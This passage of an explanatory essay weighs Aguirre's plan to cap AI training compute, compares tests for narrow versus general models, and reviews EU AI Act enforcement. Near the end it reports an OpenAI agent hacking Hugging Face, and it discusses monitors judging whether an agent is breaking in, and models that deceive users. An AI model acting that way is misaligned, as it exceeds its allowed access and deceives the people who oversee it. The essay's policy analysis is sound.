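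In Aguirre's example of how to start, the US government asks companies to pause training runs above the cap and says it may lift the pause if other countries don't take similar steps. That condition suits a coordination game, in which neither side wants to hold back alone. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then monitor chip use.

If a system below the caps is highly general, capable and autonomous, its developer would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could halt dangerous work. Ordinary liability would apply if the developer showed that the system is weak, passive, narrow or reliably controllable, or that it used well under the maximum computation. A system counts as narrow if its developer designed and trained it specifically for a fixed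 and quite limited set of tasks. Aguirre would still regulate some narrow systems strictly, such as one expert in virology.

Liability addresses the part of the problem caused by companies ignoring harm to others. It works less well for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive to order payment. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants it mainly as a quick measure while governments set up licensing.

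The caps would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved at that rate, a system that needs $10^{27}$ FLOP today would need only $10^{25}$ FLOP in about five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, which would then cover more and more ordinary computers. Aguirre accepts this and presents the caps as a way to gain time.

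### Whether waiting keeps the option open

Aguirre wants that time mainly because people can end a delay later but may never be able to undo a disaster. The argument depends on the assumptions that waiting makes AGI safer, that the losses from waiting are bearable, and that other developers wait too.

Delaying AGI would harm people who would have lived longer with it. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and the world waits 20 years, roughly the delay Tegmark has in mind, 120 million people would die who could have been saved. A disaster that killed everyone alive would kill 8 billion people, about 67 times as many, so waiting saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, waiting would have to lower the chance by more than 7.5 points.

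Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects safety research to halve it should therefore wait in either case. Someone who puts it at 1% should not, at least when counting only people now alive. Counting future generations makes extinction a much greater loss, which strengthens the case for waiting. In all of these calculations, waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to make AGI safer.

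Whether others wait may matter even more. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of disaster by building AGI now and a 2% risk after a long delay, while a careless rival would run a 15% risk. If $r$ is the chance that the rival builds first, the risk from waiting is

$$0.15\,r + 0.02\,(1-r)$$

This is about 6% when $r$ is 30% and about 12% when $r$ is 80%. With these invented figures, waiting is safer only if the chance that the rival builds first is below about 62%. The asymmetry is therefore a strong argument for an agreement that everyone keeps, but a weaker one for a single company stopping. The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's system would prevent the rival from causing a disaster later. If it wouldn't, building first would add the risk from the careful developer's system to the risk from the rival's.

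### How an inspector could tell a narrow system from a general one

Any agreement to stop at narrow systems would need a way to recognise them. An inspector could look at how much computation went into training a model, what its developer intends it for, or how many kinds of task it can do.

The European Union's AI Act has had to distinguish general models from narrow ones because it places special duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test, because the Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks a model must be able to do. Under this test, a model probably counts as general-purpose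 if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a billion weights reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It does not count a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even at $10^{24}$ FLOP, but it may count a versatile model below the threshold.

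The table applies each test to three invented models.

| Test | Weather model, $10^{24}$ FLOP | Broad language model sold only for medical use, $10^{25}$ FLOP | Small but versatile language model, $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation alone, with a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP | General | General | Narrow |
| Intended use | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Breadth of tasks it can do | Narrow | General | General |
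| The Commission's approach | Narrow | General | General, as an exception |

A test based only on training computation misclassifies the weather model and the small language model, but it is still useful because an inspector can estimate computation before training ends and large computing centres are hard to hide. Intended use is the easiest test to cheat, since a developer can relabel a product without changing the model. A product with a narrow purpose can also run on a general model, as Microsoft's diagnostic system does.

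Testing breadth directly gives the right answer for all three, and it doesn't take many tests. Suppose a model can do 5% of the tasks outside its declared domain. If an inspector picks 59 of those tasks at random, the chance that the model can do at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%$$

The inspector would first have to switch off the product's restrictions, and perhaps fine-tune the model a little to bring out hidden knowledge. But a small random sample of tasks is a poor way to find one dangerous skill in an otherwise narrow model. If only one task in 10,000 involves that skill, a sample of 59 will miss it more than 99% of the time, so an inspector worried about virology has to include virology tasks deliberately.

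Experts also disagree about borderline systems. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without being told the rules, as strongly general, while Morris and colleagues class its close relative AlphaZero as narrow. A treaty would need a list of agreed tasks and a passing score, which would give developers a reason to build systems that score just below the threshold.

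### The European rules now in force

The AI Act does not require developers to stop at narrow systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and none of them concerns generality. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.

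The Act places more duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. They can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than the leading ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most companies that fine-tune a general model for medical or legal work are therefore exempt from those duties.

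The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

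Even this fairly light system is hard to run. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The $10^{25}$ threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass it (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

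The Act also leaves out much of what an agreement between rival states would have to cover. Aguirre points out that it exempts military AI, and that it restricts what companies may deploy in the EU but does not prevent them from developing AGI. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release.

### Defence and safety research

The strongest objection to stopping at narrow systems is that general ones already exist. An attacker with a general model can look for flaws in unfamiliar software, write a convincing email to an employee and change plans when one approach fails. A defender with a fixed set of narrow tools may miss an attack that nobody foresaw.

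People may also need general systems to supervise other general systems. Stan notes that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To tell from an agent's records whether it is doing its job or breaking in, a monitor has to understand the job, the software and what the agent's owner would have allowed. Much safety research, such as finding out why a model deceives its users, is also open-ended. And researchers can't study how advanced general models fail without having them.

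Some people conclude that careful developers should stay at the front of the race. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark describes them as one of two camps in AI safety, the one that wants to race to superintelligence "safely" (his quotation marks).

Aguirre replies that bounded tools can do much of the defensive work. Instead of a race to AGI, Keep The Future Human proposes a government programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings. It would develop security features for chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. The rewriting suits a task-bounded system well because the tool only has to take in a program and return a new version with a proof that certain kinds of flaw are absent. A proof checker can confirm the result, so users don't have to trust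 the tool. This leaves fewer flaws for an attacker's model to find, however general that model is.

This reply is convincing for flaws that people can define precisely. It applies much less to an employee who gives a password to a caller with a cloned voice, or to a monitor that has to judge an agent's intentions. Writing specifications for secure software also requires knowing what each program is supposed to do, and a hospital may have hundreds of programs that nobody has fully documented.

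Aguirre's plan would still let defenders use general systems up to about human level, under regulation, and would forbid only those that cross the gates. The defence argument is therefore a good reason to keep existing general models and, if attackers are subject to the same limits, a weaker reason to build more powerful ones. But criminals and hostile states may ignore the caps, and better algorithms will make the caps easier to evade each year. If the computation needed does fall a hundredfold in five years, defenders would have roughly that long to secure the most important software.
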